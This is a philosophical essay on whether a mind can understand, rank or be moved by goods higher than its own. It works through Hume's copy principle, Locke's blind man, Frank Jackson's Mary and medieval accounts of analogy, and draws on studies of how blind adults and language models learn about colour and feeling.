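# Whether a mind can understand values higher than its own

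## What it means to understand a value and to call one higher

Philosophers have long asked whether a mind can understand values higher than its own, a question that belongs partly to ethics and partly to the theory of knowledge. A good is something worth having, doing or being, and a value is a standard by which someone counts things as good. The question is whether anyone can grasp, rank or be moved by a good higher than any they have experienced or can appreciate now, and whether they can do so only by comparing it with things they already know.

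The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), doubted that a selfish heart could "easily conceive the heights of friendship and generosity". That seems right, but "conceive" can mean several things. A wholly selfish man whose neighbour tells him about deep friendship might succeed or fail at each of at least five things: identifying it, imagining it, justifying it, ranking it and being moved by it.

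### Five parts of understanding

To identify a value is to pick it out by a description, and a selfish man may do this fairly well. If his neighbour explains that deep friends each want the other's good for its own sake, he can use that description to tell friends from business partners and to predict who would stay up all night at the hospital for whom. A swindler who exploits other people's loyalties has to be better at this than most people.

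Imagining a value means knowing what it is like to live with it, and the description helps the selfish man much less with this. Hume says that when he hears that somebody is in love, he easily understands and forms a fair conception of the person's situation, but never mistakes that conception for the passion itself. He compares memory to a mirror that shows its objects truly but in fainter colours. Someone who has been in love can at least consult such a memory, but the selfish man has no memory of friendship.

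To justify a value is to see why it is good. Suppose a man trusts his neighbour and comes to believe, purely on her word, that friendship is among the best things in a life. Even if this is true, he doesn't know what makes it true. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* reports the philosopher Hopkins's view that other people's word might give us moral knowledge, but that knowledge resting on their word alone is unusable because morality requires us to grasp the reasons for ourselves. To see why friendship is good, the man would have to follow his neighbour's explanation, put it in his own words and draw the conclusion from the reasons without her help.

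A person can also respond well to a value without being able to explain it. Samuel Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, describes someone who remembers on a Sunday morning that they promised to help a friend move house. Thoughts of jogging or staying in bed fade, and the person starts wondering what to wear for carrying furniture. They understand how the promise bears on their morning, though they may have no theory of why promises bind.

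Ranking a value means placing it correctly against other values. People can understand why two goods matter and still rank them wrongly. Dishaw adapts a case from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student in occupied France was torn between joining the resistance and staying with his grieving mother. If the student ought to stay and decides to go, he makes a mistake, but he is very different from a man who doesn't see his mother's loneliness as a reason to stay.

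The last part of understanding a value is being moved by it. The selfish man could pass every test so far without being moved. Aristotle gives this part great weight. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he takes up the opinion that enjoying the things we ought to enjoy, and hating what we ought to hate, has the greatest bearing on virtue of character.

Two cases from Dishaw suggest that being cold can be a failure of understanding, not only of character. In the first, a hedge fund manager plans to buy the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need and raise its price. He can explain perfectly well that this would be wrong because he could never justify it to the people who would have to go without. But he doesn't treat the wrongness as a reason against doing it, and concludes that he should do whatever makes the most money. To test whether only his motives are at fault, Dishaw compares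 him with a second manager, who concludes that he should *not* raise the price but raises it anyway because the profit is too tempting. The second manager's failing is purely one of motive, but the first manager's can't be, since he never even concludes that he shouldn't raise the price.

In terms of the five parts, the first manager can justify the standard he breaks but leaves it out when he ranks his reasons. The weak-willed manager ranks his reasons correctly but is not moved enough. Dishaw does not count motivation as part of understanding, and many philosophers would agree. Being moved still belongs on the list, because people who complain that the selfish man "just doesn't understand" friendship often mean that it does not move him.

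### Three senses of "superior"

A superior value ranks above another, and it can do so in three senses.

A higher value may be a better kind of good for the same person. Deep friendship would then be better *for the selfish man* than the flattery he now gets, by whatever standard determines how well his life goes. This superiority is strong if any amount of friendship, however small, is better than any amount of flattery, however large, and weak if this holds only for some amounts of friendship.

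A higher value may be a better justified standard. For example, a man may believe that an insult to his family calls for violent revenge, while his cousin believes that a court should deal with it. If the cousin's standard is higher, it is because better reasons support it. The first man's life might well go worse if he adopted that standard, perhaps because his relatives would disown him, but that would not count against the standard.

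A higher value may also be a good that only a more capable mind can experience. Hume thinks everyone will admit that other beings may have senses of which we can form no conception. Suppose one of them uses such a sense to enjoy something finer than music. A selfish man might one day learn what friendship is by making a friend, but no amount of practice will give him the organ he would need to share that being's enjoyment.

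The five parts of understanding and the three senses of "higher" make fifteen pairs, and the answer may differ from pair to pair. The description "whatever that creature enjoys through its extra sense" identifies a good in a way, but doesn't help anyone imagine it. The man who believes in blood feuds might follow every step of his cousin's argument without being moved by it at all. A reader of novels might imagine friendship vividly without knowing whether to rank it above solitude. So a claim that we can or can't understand higher values is hard to assess until someone says which part and which sense they mean. An argument that succeeds for one pair can easily seem to settle the rest.

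### Height and strength

Calling a value higher is also ambiguous because people tend to hear "higher" as "more urgent". Nicolai Hartmann (1882–1950) separates the two in *Moral Values*, the second volume of his *Ethics*, where he distinguishes a value's height from its strength. A value's height shows in how much we admire someone for fulfilling it, and its strength in how gravely we regard a violation.

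Violating a lower value is often worse than violating a higher one. Murder is the worst crime, but merely refraining from it does not bring a man to the moral level of a loving friend. Theft is more blameworthy than ill will, although property is a far lower value than kindness. People admire heroism, but its absence is at most a human weakness. They find a breach of trust revolting, yet think trustworthiness merely commendable.

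Hartmann pictures each value as a scale running from violation at the bottom to fulfilment at the top, with a single line of indifference crossing all the scales. The scale for honesty lies almost entirely below the line, because stealing is criminal but not stealing has almost no merit. Radiant virtue, his term for the gift of imparting spiritual goods to other people, is near the other extreme. Almost its whole scale lies above the line, because lacking it is no fault and having it comes close to perfection.

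Hartmann argues that the lower value has the stronger claim because people can usually realise higher values only where the lower ones are already secure. A hungry man loses his sense for spiritual enjoyments, and when the legal order collapses, goods that no law ever protected are ruined too. Safety can therefore come first in this respect without being better than goods like friendship, which depend on it and give people a reason to want it.

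This matters for judging what somebody understands. If the selfish man bolts his door before he looks for friends, his choice may reflect the strength of safety, and it tells us little about which of the two he thinks higher. People who discover a higher value can make the opposite mistake. Hartmann warns that those who adopt a new morality too easily discard all the lower values, and that this does damage even if the new morality really is higher. His example is Friedrich Nietzsche, who in Hartmann's view was right to place love of distant future people above love of one's neighbour, but wrong to suppose that the first didn't need the second.

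Hartmann says the inverse relation is clear between values that lie far apart in rank but fails for fine differences. It also fails between ordinary goods and the virtues, because nobody can destroy another person's goods without also wronging the person. His evidence is thinner than his confident tone suggests. It consists of reactions such as admiration, contempt and horror, and a reader who reacts differently will rank the values differently. But the distinction itself still holds, because it needs only a few clear cases in which the more urgent thing is not the better one.

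Hartmann acknowledges that "higher" has no definition. He examines five marks of a higher value proposed by the German philosopher Max Scheler, including how long the value lasts, whether people can share it without dividing it, and how deeply, rather than how intensely, it satisfies. He finds these marks too crude. They place moral values above biological ones, which is obvious without a test, but they give little help in ranking moral values against one another. He thinks people recognize a value's rank by feeling, because whoever feels a value also feels its rank.

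If that is right, ranking is harder to separate from imagining than the list of five parts suggests, and the selfish man, who feels nothing of friendship, would seem badly placed to rank it. But Hartmann also makes two concessions that weaken this conclusion. First, a person sees only a fragment of the scale, so a value that feels higher within that fragment may turn out to be lower on a wider view. Second, he accepts from Scheler that someone can sense that there is a value higher than the one before them without feeling that higher value at all. In that case, they partly grasp the rank of a good whose content they cannot yet imagine.

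### Lacking a concept, an experience or a motive

When the selfish man fails to understand friendship, he may be missing any of three different things, which are easy to confuse.

He may lack the concept. If he has never thought of wanting another person's good for its own sake, he will take "friend" to mean "useful ally" and misread most of what his neighbour says. Or he may have the concept but lack the experience, like someone who knows what wine is but has never tasted any. Or he may lack the motive. Perhaps he once had a close friend and remembers exactly what it was like, but no longer cares. A good explanation might give him the concept, but it would do little to supply the experience and may be useless for supplying the motive, which is presumably why Aristotle speaks of educating the young by steering them with pleasure and pain.

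The three can look identical from outside. Psychologists have met a version of this problem in people with high levels of psychopathy, a trait associated with callous and antisocial behaviour. Such people may misunderstand what society counts as wrong, or they may understand it and hold different standards. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that tested these explanations on American online workers with varying levels of psychopathy. Some participants said whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. If misunderstanding society were the only factor, psychopathy should correlate with the answers equally in both groups. The results suggested that misunderstanding and different personal standards both play a part.

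Other findings are mixed. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) report the result given in the title, which fits the idea that such people judge as others do but are not moved by their judgment. But *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person may be able to apply just by knowing what the words mean. That study separated judgments about causing physical harm from judgments about causing emotional distress, and found that psychopathy did affect moral judgment.

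I would use these studies for little more than the distinction between knowing what society disapproves of and having one's own view of what is acceptable. The first is close to merely identifying a value, and the second has more to do with ranking values than with being moved by them. The studies do show that a correct answer on a questionnaire can leave it unclear which part of understanding produced it.

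### Two claims about the limit

Most doubts about higher values rest on two claims. The first, which is mainly about identifying and imagining a value, is that a mind must build its ideas of higher goods from ideas it already has. The selfish man, for example, can approach friendship only through something familiar, such as his fondness for a dog or his loyalty to himself. The second, which is mainly about justifying and ranking values, is that a mind cannot judge what is above it. Even if the selfish man forms some idea of friendship, he cannot tell whether it is better than what he has, or distinguish a person who knows a higher good from one who only claims to. The two claims are independent, because someone could form a good idea of a value from familiar materials and still judge its worth badly, while someone else could have excellent grounds for believing that a good is higher, perhaps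 from the lives of the people who have it, with almost no idea what it is like.

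## Whether the idea of a good must be copied from experience

The claim that a mind must build its ideas of higher goods from ideas it already has depends on a theory about where ideas come from. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume divides everything in the mind into impressions and ideas. Impressions are sensations, passions and emotions as people first have them, and ideas are the fainter images of these that people use when they think, remember or imagine.

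Some ideas are complex, which means they have parts. The idea of an apple, for example, combines a colour, a taste and a smell. A complex idea need not copy anything we have experienced, so Hume could imagine the New Jerusalem, a city with golden pavements and ruby walls, without having seen such a city. A simple idea, such as the idea of a single colour, has no parts for the imagination to put together. Hume holds that every simple idea copies an earlier simple impression, a claim philosophers call the copy principle.

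### The argument and its hedges

In the second section of the *Enquiry*, Hume illustrates the copy principle with several people who lack an experience and therefore lack an idea. He never turns these cases into an argument about higher goods, but they suggest one:

1. Every simple idea copies an earlier impression.
2. A higher good contains a simple feeling that the lower mind has never had.
3. So the lower mind has no idea of that feeling.
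4. So the lower mind cannot form the idea of the higher good.

Hume's strongest cases come from the senses. He says that a blind man can form no notion of colours, nor a deaf man of sounds. The same is true of people whose senses work but who have never encountered the relevant object, such as those who have never tasted wine. The *Treatise* uses the taste of pineapple as its example.

Hume is more careful about the passions. He thinks all or nearly all people have felt every passion that belongs to their species, and he says the rule holds for passions only "in a less degree". He says a selfish heart cannot *easily* conceive the *heights* of friendship, which leaves open that it might conceive them with effort, or conceive of a humbler friendship easily. He drops these hedges for beings with senses that humans lack. So he asserts the argument's conclusion without qualification only for goods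 that need a more capable mind, and makes a much weaker claim about friendship.

Hume also gives a case where a mind fails to understand something lower than its own values. A man of mild manners, he says, can form no idea of inveterate revenge or cruelty. If he is right, the gentle man is as ignorant of cruelty as the cruel man is of gentleness, so the ignorance doesn't depend on how high the value is. The argument is about unfamiliar feelings, and it applies to higher goods only so far as they contain such feelings.

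### Whether every simple idea copies an impression

Hume defends the copy principle by observation. Whenever he examines a simple idea, he finds a resembling impression that came before it. People teach a child what scarlet is by showing the child something scarlet, not by getting the child to think of scarlet. A person with a sense organ that has never worked lacks both the impressions of that sense and the matching ideas. Hume challenges anyone who disagrees to produce a simple idea that has no matching impression.

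So the principle is a generalisation, and a good counterexample should weaken it. But Hume also uses it to test whether words mean anything. When he suspects that a philosophical term is meaningless, he asks which impression the supposed idea came from. If nobody can name one, he takes this to confirm his suspicion. Owen, in *Hume and the Mechanics of Mind*, suggests that this use is perhaps the most important thing about the principle.

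These two uses are hard to reconcile. Suppose a mystic reports an idea of a good that resembles nothing she has ever felt. Her report looks like the counterexample Hume asked for. But if he applies his test, he will decide that her word stands for no idea, and no such report could ever count against him. He can fairly treat a well-supported generalisation as grounds for suspicion, but not for dismissing her without looking further.

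Hume himself supplies the most famous counterexample. A man has seen every colour except one shade of blue. When he looks at all the other blues arranged from deepest to lightest, he will notice a gap where two neighbouring shades differ more than the rest. Hume expects nearly everyone to agree that the man could fill this gap from his imagination. He would then have a simple idea not copied from any impression. Hume admits this but sets the example aside as too singular to justify changing the general rule.

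The exception isn't all that singular, and it may cover many ideas. The man succeeds because blues form a series and he knows the shades on both sides of the gap. Sounds, temperatures and degrees of sweetness also form series, and so do many feelings. Someone who has had casual friendships and a lifelong one could probably imagine a friendship of middling depth.

The example of the missing shade is less helpful for higher goods, because they don't usually lie in a gap between goods a person already knows. If deep friendship is the far end of a series of which a man knows only the beginning, he is like someone who has seen only pale blues and has to imagine the darkest one. He knows it must be darker, but he has no shade beyond it from which to judge how much darker. If the higher good isn't in the series at all, the example doesn't help, because he is like someone who has seen only blues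 and has to imagine red.

Hume discusses an idea that lies beyond the end of a series, the idea of God as an infinitely intelligent, wise and good being. He says we form it by reflecting on our own minds and increasing without limit the goodness and wisdom we find there. He offers this as evidence for the copy principle, since it traces even the idea of God to our experience of ourselves. But it also makes the principle harder to use against higher goods, because it implies that a person of ordinary goodness can form an idea of a goodness far above their own.

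How much that idea contains depends on what "increasing without limit" means. It may mean following a rule, in which people start with the kindness they know and suppose that there is always more of it. People think about endless series of numbers this way, without picturing all the numbers. Or it may mean picturing the result, which presumably nobody can do with boundless kindness. The rule lets people identify a higher goodness and say that it is higher, but it doesn't tell them what having it would be like.

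The rule also needs the right starting point. If friendship is strongly superior to flattery, someone who imagines more and more flattery will never arrive at the idea of anything as good as friendship. They have to start instead from some fondness or loyalty of their own. A person who has nothing of the right kind could only start from something that resembles it. That is the method of analogical description, which has difficulties of its own.

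### Scarlet and the trumpet

John Locke made fun of the idea that words could replace a missing sensation. *Aligning sensations* (Spence and Di Stefano, 2026) quotes his story, from *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), of a studious blind man who had worked hard, with the help of books and friends, to understand the names of colours. One day the man boasted that he now knew what scarlet was. When a friend asked him what it was, he answered that it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke concludes that anybody who hopes to get a simple idea from a definition will end up with the same sort of understanding.

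Locke's story works only if the answer is ridiculous, and it is less ridiculous than he supposed, because many sighted people have made the same match. Spence and Di Stefano cite the composer Joachim Raff, the painter Wassily Kandinsky and Oscar Wilde, who compared Salome's vermilion lips to a scarlet blast of trumpets. They also describe a recent dataset in which red was among the colours that people most strongly associated with the trumpet, while the trombone and French horn went with darker or cooler colours. Nobody is sure why, but scarlet and trumpets are both rousing and both strike people as bright, and soldiers used to parade in scarlet to the sound of trumpets.

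So the blind man had learned something true about scarlet, probably about its effect on people. But it seems obvious that he hadn't learned what he boasted of. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, whom Spence and Di Stefano also quote, thought such comparisons were of little use, as anyone who has seen red can tell. He was more hopeful about describing the *structure* of perception to someone who lacks it, though he expected even that to leave something out.

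One could test the blind man by restoring his sight and asking him to pick out scarlet from a row of colours. Spence and Di Stefano know of no research that has tried this. The nearest evidence concerns shapes. In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether a blind person who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch could also tell them apart on first seeing them. *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration* describes five children, aged between 8 and 17, who had little or no sight until doctors treated them. They could distinguish objects by sight, but they couldn't connect what they saw with the objects they already knew by touch. The sample is small, but the blind man's task seems harder, because people can perceive shape by both touch and sight, while the sound of a trumpet gives no direct information about colour. He would probably need some luck to pick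 out scarlet.

### What Mary gains

Locke's blind man had little information about colour, so his case leaves open whether a fuller description would have been enough. In 1982 the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson proposed a case without this limitation. He imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television she has learned every physical fact about colour and about what happens in people who see it. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns something, and concluded that some facts are not physical.

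The argument's earlier step, that even a complete description can leave out what an experience is like, matters more here than whether its conclusion follows. *Temperature, Color and the Brain* quotes Jackson's remark that the same style of argument would work for taste, hearing and the bodily sensations. The paper also points out that Mary has already seen black, white and shades of grey, which many colour scientists count as colours, and that she sees them with the same cone cells she will later use for red. Her eyes work, but she has never seen a red object. Most selfish people are more like her than like the blind man, because they could make a friend but haven't.

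David Lewis argued in *What Experience Teaches* (1988) that Mary gains abilities rather than information. She can now imagine seeing red, remember it afterwards and recognise it when she sees it again. Similarly, someone who has read everything about balance and steering may learn no new fact when they learn to ride a bicycle, but they gain a new ability. Lewis thought that having an experience is the only practical way to get these abilities, but that in principle sufficiently precise brain surgery might also provide them. If he is right, the copy principle describes how people happen to learn but doesn't set an absolute limit on what they could think.

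This is fairly good news for the selfish man. If Lewis is right, his neighbour's description need not leave out any fact about friendship, including how good it is. But he would still be at a disadvantage without the missing abilities. He can't imagine what it would be like to have a friend, and when somebody offers him friendship, he may not recognise it and may wonder what they are after.

Earl Conee and Michael Tye have both challenged Lewis's reply. Conee imagined Martha, who can visualise any shade that lies between two shades she has seen, but who has never seen or pictured cherry red. She is able to imagine cherry red, but until she does, she doesn't know what it is like. (She is very close to Hume's man with the missing blue, just before he imagines it.) Tye argued that someone can have the knowledge without two of the three abilities. While Mary is looking at one exact shade of red,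 she surely knows what that shade is like, even if it is so specific that a minute later she can't recall it or tell it from its neighbours.

These cases do seem to show that knowing what an experience is like is more than having Lewis's abilities. Whether the missing knowledge also concerns the experience's *worth* depends on the good. If wine is good mainly because of how it tastes, a person who doesn't know the taste doesn't know the main reason for drinking it. The philosopher L. A. Paul builds her account of transformative experience on choices where something like this is true. But if a fair court is better than a blood feud, the reason has little to do with what it is like to experience one.

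### What people born blind know about colour

Philosophers argued for centuries about what blind people could understand before anyone asked many blind people. Locke thought that a blind person who heard that marigolds are yellow might suppose that "yellow" referred to their texture, as Kim (2019) recounts. Psychologists have since tested what people born blind know about colour, and the results differ from what Locke expected.

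Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 people who were blind from birth with 19 sighted people. Barratt (2021) summarises the study in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*. Participants named a common colour for each of 54 objects, and sight made a large difference to their answers. For example, practically all the sighted participants said that bananas are yellow, but only half of the blind participants did.

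Kim and colleagues then asked participants how likely two objects of the same kind were to share a colour. Both groups expected two strawberries to match because they grow that way, and two stop signs to match because their colour helps them work as signs. Neither group expected two books to match. With real objects, the blind participants also distinguished natural things from things like books, though somewhat less sharply.

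Participants might have remembered such facts from conversation, so the researchers also invented some objects. They described a remote island whose people use green gems for power and spray odourless chemicals from yellow devices, then asked how likely the next gem or sprayer was to be the same colour. The blind and sighted participants still reasoned in much the same way. Both groups also gave similar explanations when the researchers asked why real objects have their colours. For things like stop signs, about half the explanations in each group appealed to convention, and about a quarter to making the object easy to see.

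The blind participants didn't know some of the facts about which things have which colours, which people mostly learn by looking or by being told. But they had a good theory of what colour is and why things have it. This is nearly the reverse of what Locke's marigold would suggest.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, looked more closely at how such a theory works. They asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and mild painkillers. In each pair, having many colours would help one object serve its purpose but be irrelevant or distracting in the other.

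The researchers used 40 of the sighted participants as a reference group and measured how closely each remaining participant's ordering of the objects matched the group's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The other sighted participants averaged 0.72 and the blind participants 0.59. Blind participants' estimates also correlated with separate ratings of how much colourfulness helps each object do its job (0.82, compared with 0.84 for sighted participants). When asked for reasons, a sighted participant mentioned the fairy tale books at home, while a blind participant explained that the books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention.

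The groups differed more on a finer measure, the difference in colours *within* each pair. The two sighted samples agreed at 0.86, but blind and sighted people agreed at only 0.51. Hauptman and colleagues suggest that sighted people partly consult visual memories, while blind people rely more on what the maker would have intended. On this account, people can work out most of the answer by reasoning, and visual memory adds detail.

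People born blind also know a lot about how colours relate to one another, which is the kind of structure Nagel had in mind. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that they know red is closer to orange than to green, and that people arrange colours in a circle. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from early in life agree with sighted people that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly.

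Their knowledge has limits. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes earlier work in which blind and sighted participants agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. In another experiment, most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but they didn't use colour to sort them into groups. They knew the colours but didn't find them important, perhaps because colour makes no difference to how they shop or cook.

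Hume's claim that a blind man can form no notion of colours is therefore false on most ordinary meanings of "notion". A person who can say what colours are for, which ones are alike and which invented objects will share a colour has a notion of colour. But none of these experiments tests whether a blind participant knows what red looks like, and it is hard to see how a questionnaire could. Even if blind participants agreed with sighted people on every item, that would not refute Hume's narrower claim that they cannot know what a colour looks like.

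Another reason to be careful in applying these results to higher goods is that people born blind can learn about colour from sighted people, whose conversation and books contain a great deal of information about it. The selfish man can likewise learn about friendship from the people around him, most of whom have friends. But if only a more capable mind could enjoy a good, nobody could teach us the equivalent of the colour circle unless such minds existed and talked to us.

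### Learning from words alone

A blind person can still hold a strawberry, smell it and hear someone call it ripe. Language models are programs that learn statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text, so they come closer to having only words. They are therefore a useful, if odd, test of how much of a concept can be learned from words.

Hauptman and colleagues gave their colour task to a text-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Agreement between its estimates and those of blind and sighted people was about 0.5, lower than the agreement among people. When asked about instruction manuals, it wrote that most of those "I've seen" have a base colour, an accent colour and black text. It had never seen one, so the phrase presumably came from the sighted people who wrote its training text. A fluent answer about an experience is therefore poor evidence of having had it.

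Other researchers have had people and models rate thousands of words on scales, such as how pleasant a word is or how strongly it brings to mind a smell or a movement of the hand. In a study of this kind published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Xu and colleagues found that the models agreed closely with people on features that don't depend on the senses or on movement, and less closely on features that do. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) similarly reports that models could largely learn some features, including emotion, from language alone, but that their knowledge of sensation and movement was impoverished.

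That looks like support for a modest copy principle that applies mainly to the senses, but the sensory gap may not be permanent. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a recent study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's sensory ratings for other words. The model improved by learning from more human reports, without any sensory experience of its own, so part of the original gap must have come from what people happen to write down.

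The finding about emotion also needs a qualification. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models abstract words, such as "justice", and asked for the properties, situations or associations that came to mind, which is a less guided task than rating. Psychologists had earlier asked people to do the same. Chlapanis and colleagues sorted the answers into four groups: sensation and movement, emotion and inner states, social life, and mere word association.

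The models produced too many word associations and too few properties related to emotions and inner states. Over 293 words, the best model's pattern of answers correlated with the human pattern at about 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. A second experiment with different words and categories gave 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models did not reliably do better. The human figures compare groups, so one person's answers would also fall short of them, but the gap is still very wide.

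The same models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues named the features for them. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including emotion, morality and colour, and results did improve with model size on this task. The best model reached a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, against a ceiling of about 0.89. So a learner can know how much a word has to do with feeling when asked, and still not think of the feeling when nobody asks. Similarly, a selfish man who has read many novels might be able to answer any question about what friends feel for each other, but might never think about it unless asked.

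These comparisons show that text written by people with feelings and senses contains a lot of information about both. They don't settle what a person could learn from words, because people and models learn very differently.

### Whether love behaves like a colour

The argument works only if higher goods contain simple feelings, and Hume thought that at least some do. Owen explains that Hume treats all the passions, including love, as simple and uniform impressions, so no number of words could properly define them. If that is right, the selfish man can no more get the idea of love from a description than the blind man can get the idea of scarlet.

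Yet Hume says far more about love than anyone could say about scarlet. By Owen's account, he holds that love always has another person as its object, that it feels pleasant, and that its cause gives a pleasure distinct from the love itself. In *Experiments to confirm this system*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume even proposes thought experiments about love, which begin with a companion whom he regards with neither friendship nor enmity. It is hard to imagine similar experiments on scarlet, beginning with a surface that has no colour yet.

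A description of friendship tells us a good deal about friendship, whereas a description of scarlet tells us mostly about other things, such as orange, blood and trumpets. Friends want each other's good, miss each other and keep each other's secrets. We would hesitate to call two people friends if they felt a warm glow in each other's company but didn't care at all what happened to each other. And a woman who has sat in a hospital corridor since midnight, bored and exhausted, because her friend is in surgery may feel no glow. The selfish man already has the ideas he needs to understand most of this, because he knows what it is to want something, to miss something and to wait.

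He is also unlikely to lack the feeling entirely, since, as Hume remarked, people rarely lack a whole passion. He may have been fond of a dog, or felt relieved when a brother came home. If so, he is more like the man who has seen only pale blues than like the blind man. He can build on what he has felt, though he might easily misjudge how much deeper the feeling can go. The comparison with the blind man may be about right for somebody who has never been fond of anyone or anything.

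So whether the premise that higher goods contain unfamiliar feelings is true depends on which of the three senses of "higher" is meant. It is true by definition of a good that requires an extra sense. It is partly true of friendship, which includes a feeling along with much else. It is usually false of a better justified standard. The man who believes in blood feuds can understand his cousin's view that a court should decide if he follows the reasons for it, and he doesn't need a new sensation to do that.

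### Which parts of understanding are at risk

The argument casts real doubt on whether a mind can imagine a higher good. Lewis and the experiments give little reason to think that a description alone will normally let someone know what an unfamiliar feeling is like, unless it is close to feelings they have already had.

Even if the idea of a good must be copied from experience, a person can identify a good he has never experienced, so the fourth step of the argument doesn't follow from the third. A man who can't form the idea of a certain feeling can still think of it as "the feeling my neighbour has for her friend and I have never had". He makes this complex idea out of simple ones he already has, as Hume allows. The idea picks out the right feeling, and he can learn a great deal about that feeling, as people born blind do about red.

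Not having had a feeling may prevent someone from justifying a value only where the feeling is itself the reason for it. A person may have to taste a certain wine to learn why it is worth the money. But someone who asks why friendship is good can learn that friends help each other through illness, tell each other the truth and make each other's projects possible, and none of these reasons depends on how friendship feels. How it feels to be loved is presumably a reason too, so this explanation is incomplete, but it still gives some of the reasons friendship is good.

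Similarly, a person who lacks one of the reasons for a good will tend to rank it too low, and may not notice. He can partly correct for this by relying on people who have had both of the goods being compared, if he can tell which of them to trust. The copy principle has no bearing on whether he can tell whom to trust.

A man can desire friendship even if he has no idea of its particular pleasures. This might seem to conflict with Hume's psychology, in which, Owen explains, desire often arises when we recall or anticipate a pleasure. But the man knows what pleasure is, and he can believe that friendship would bring him some. People order their first glass of wine on the same basis, usually because somebody they like has recommended it.

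## Describing a higher good through familiar things

Anyone who describes an unfamiliar good has to use words for things the listener already knows. In *The Ninety-nine Beautiful Names of God*, written around 1100, the Persian theologian al-Ghazali imagines a small boy or an impotent man asking how to know the pleasure of sex. They can wait to experience it, though the impotent man may never do so, or someone can describe it to them. Al-Ghazali thinks the best anyone can do to describe it is to remind them how delicious sweets are and say that sex is like that too.

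The impotent man learns from this answer that sex is pleasant and good. Al-Ghazali grants that this is true, and even truer of sex than of sugar. But the man will probably picture something sugary, and if he ever recovers, he will find that sex is nothing like what he pictured. He also can't tell from the comparison with sweets which pleasure is greater, so he might reasonably choose sweets over sex.

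Al-Ghazali still thinks that people need comparisons, because they can't understand anything unless something in themselves corresponds to it. If someone had never felt pleasure, he says, nobody could describe paradise in a way that would make them want it. So even a misleading comparison may move a person towards a good when a label such as "the highest good" would not.

His subject is knowledge of God. People use what they know of their own power and knowledge to think about God's, which he considers even further from ours than sex is from sugar. He calls this way of knowing inadequate. The other way would be to acquire God's attributes oneself, as the boy will come to know sex by growing up, but he calls that way closed. It is also closed for any good that requires a more capable mind, so a lesser mind can know such a good only through description.

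Some people with inadequate knowledge of a thing still know far more about it than others. Al-Ghazali compares two people who know the jurist al-Shafi'i. The jurist's porter knows that he is learned in the law and has written about it, while his disciple al-Muzani knows that learning in detail. A student who has mastered one of a scholar's ten subjects really knows a tenth of the scholar, and knows little more about the rest than that it exists.

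In his *Introduction to Perek Helek*, a twelfth-century essay on the afterlife, the Jewish philosopher Maimonides is more pessimistic about comparisons. He says that creatures with bodies can't attain spiritual delights, just as a blind man can't imagine colour and a deaf man can't experience sounds. In his view, these delights are nothing like bodily pleasures, and no analogy can explain them. But he thinks people can still tell which are higher. Even in this life, people work extraordinarily hard for honour, give up keen bodily pleasures to avoid disgrace, and pursue revenge more intensely than any bodily pleasure. He concludes that spiritual delights must surpass bodily ones by even more in the world to come.

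That argument is itself a comparison, and not a very good one. How hard people pursue something shows how much they want it, not how good it is. A man who ruins himself for revenge hasn't found a higher good than food. The more useful part of the argument is that honour pleases people without having a taste or smell. Someone who has enjoyed being respected has less reason to imagine every unfamiliar pleasure as something like a sweet taste.

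Maimonides also describes a teacher who gets a small child to read by promising nuts, figs or honey, and later, as the child grows, fine clothes and money. These are bribes, and the teacher never claims that reading is like honey. Maimonides finds this deplorable but unavoidable, and thinks that religious promises of reward help most people in the same way. People go wrong when they mistake a bribe or a figure of speech for a description. He complains of one group of believers who expect silk beds and rivers of wine in the next world.

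So a good description has to tell listeners which features of the familiar thing to keep and which to drop.

### Analogy

In question 13 of the first part of his *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274) asks how human words can apply to God. His answer is useful for any good far above the speaker.

He distinguishes three ways of using one word for two things. The word may have the same sense both times, as when we call a horse and an ox animals. It may have unrelated senses, like the "bark" of a dog and the "bark" of a tree. Or it may have different but related senses, as when we call an animal healthy, a medicine healthy because it causes health in the animal, and urine healthy because it is a sign of that health.

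Aquinas thinks "wise" can't have quite the same sense when people apply it to God. A man's wisdom is one quality among several, and he could exist without it, whereas on Aquinas's view God has no separable parts. But Aquinas also thinks the two senses must be related, because otherwise every argument from creatures to God would fail when its words changed meaning between the premises and the conclusion.

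That leaves related senses, and the relation matters. Aquinas denies that "God is good" means only that God causes good things, in the way that we call a medicine healthy because it causes health, because God also causes bodies and nobody calls God a body for that reason. His *Disputed Questions on Truth* gives a more helpful example. People say that they "see" the point of an argument because understanding is to the mind what sight is to the eye, and they don't mean that the mind has the physical parts of an eye.

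The selfish man's neighbour might apply this method by starting with his dog. She would first get him to notice that he wants the dog to be well even when its health is of no use to him. Then she would tell him that friends care about each other in the same way, but in a form that suits people, who can argue, share plans and keep secrets. Finally, she would tell him to set aside whatever applies only to dogs, such as ownership and training.

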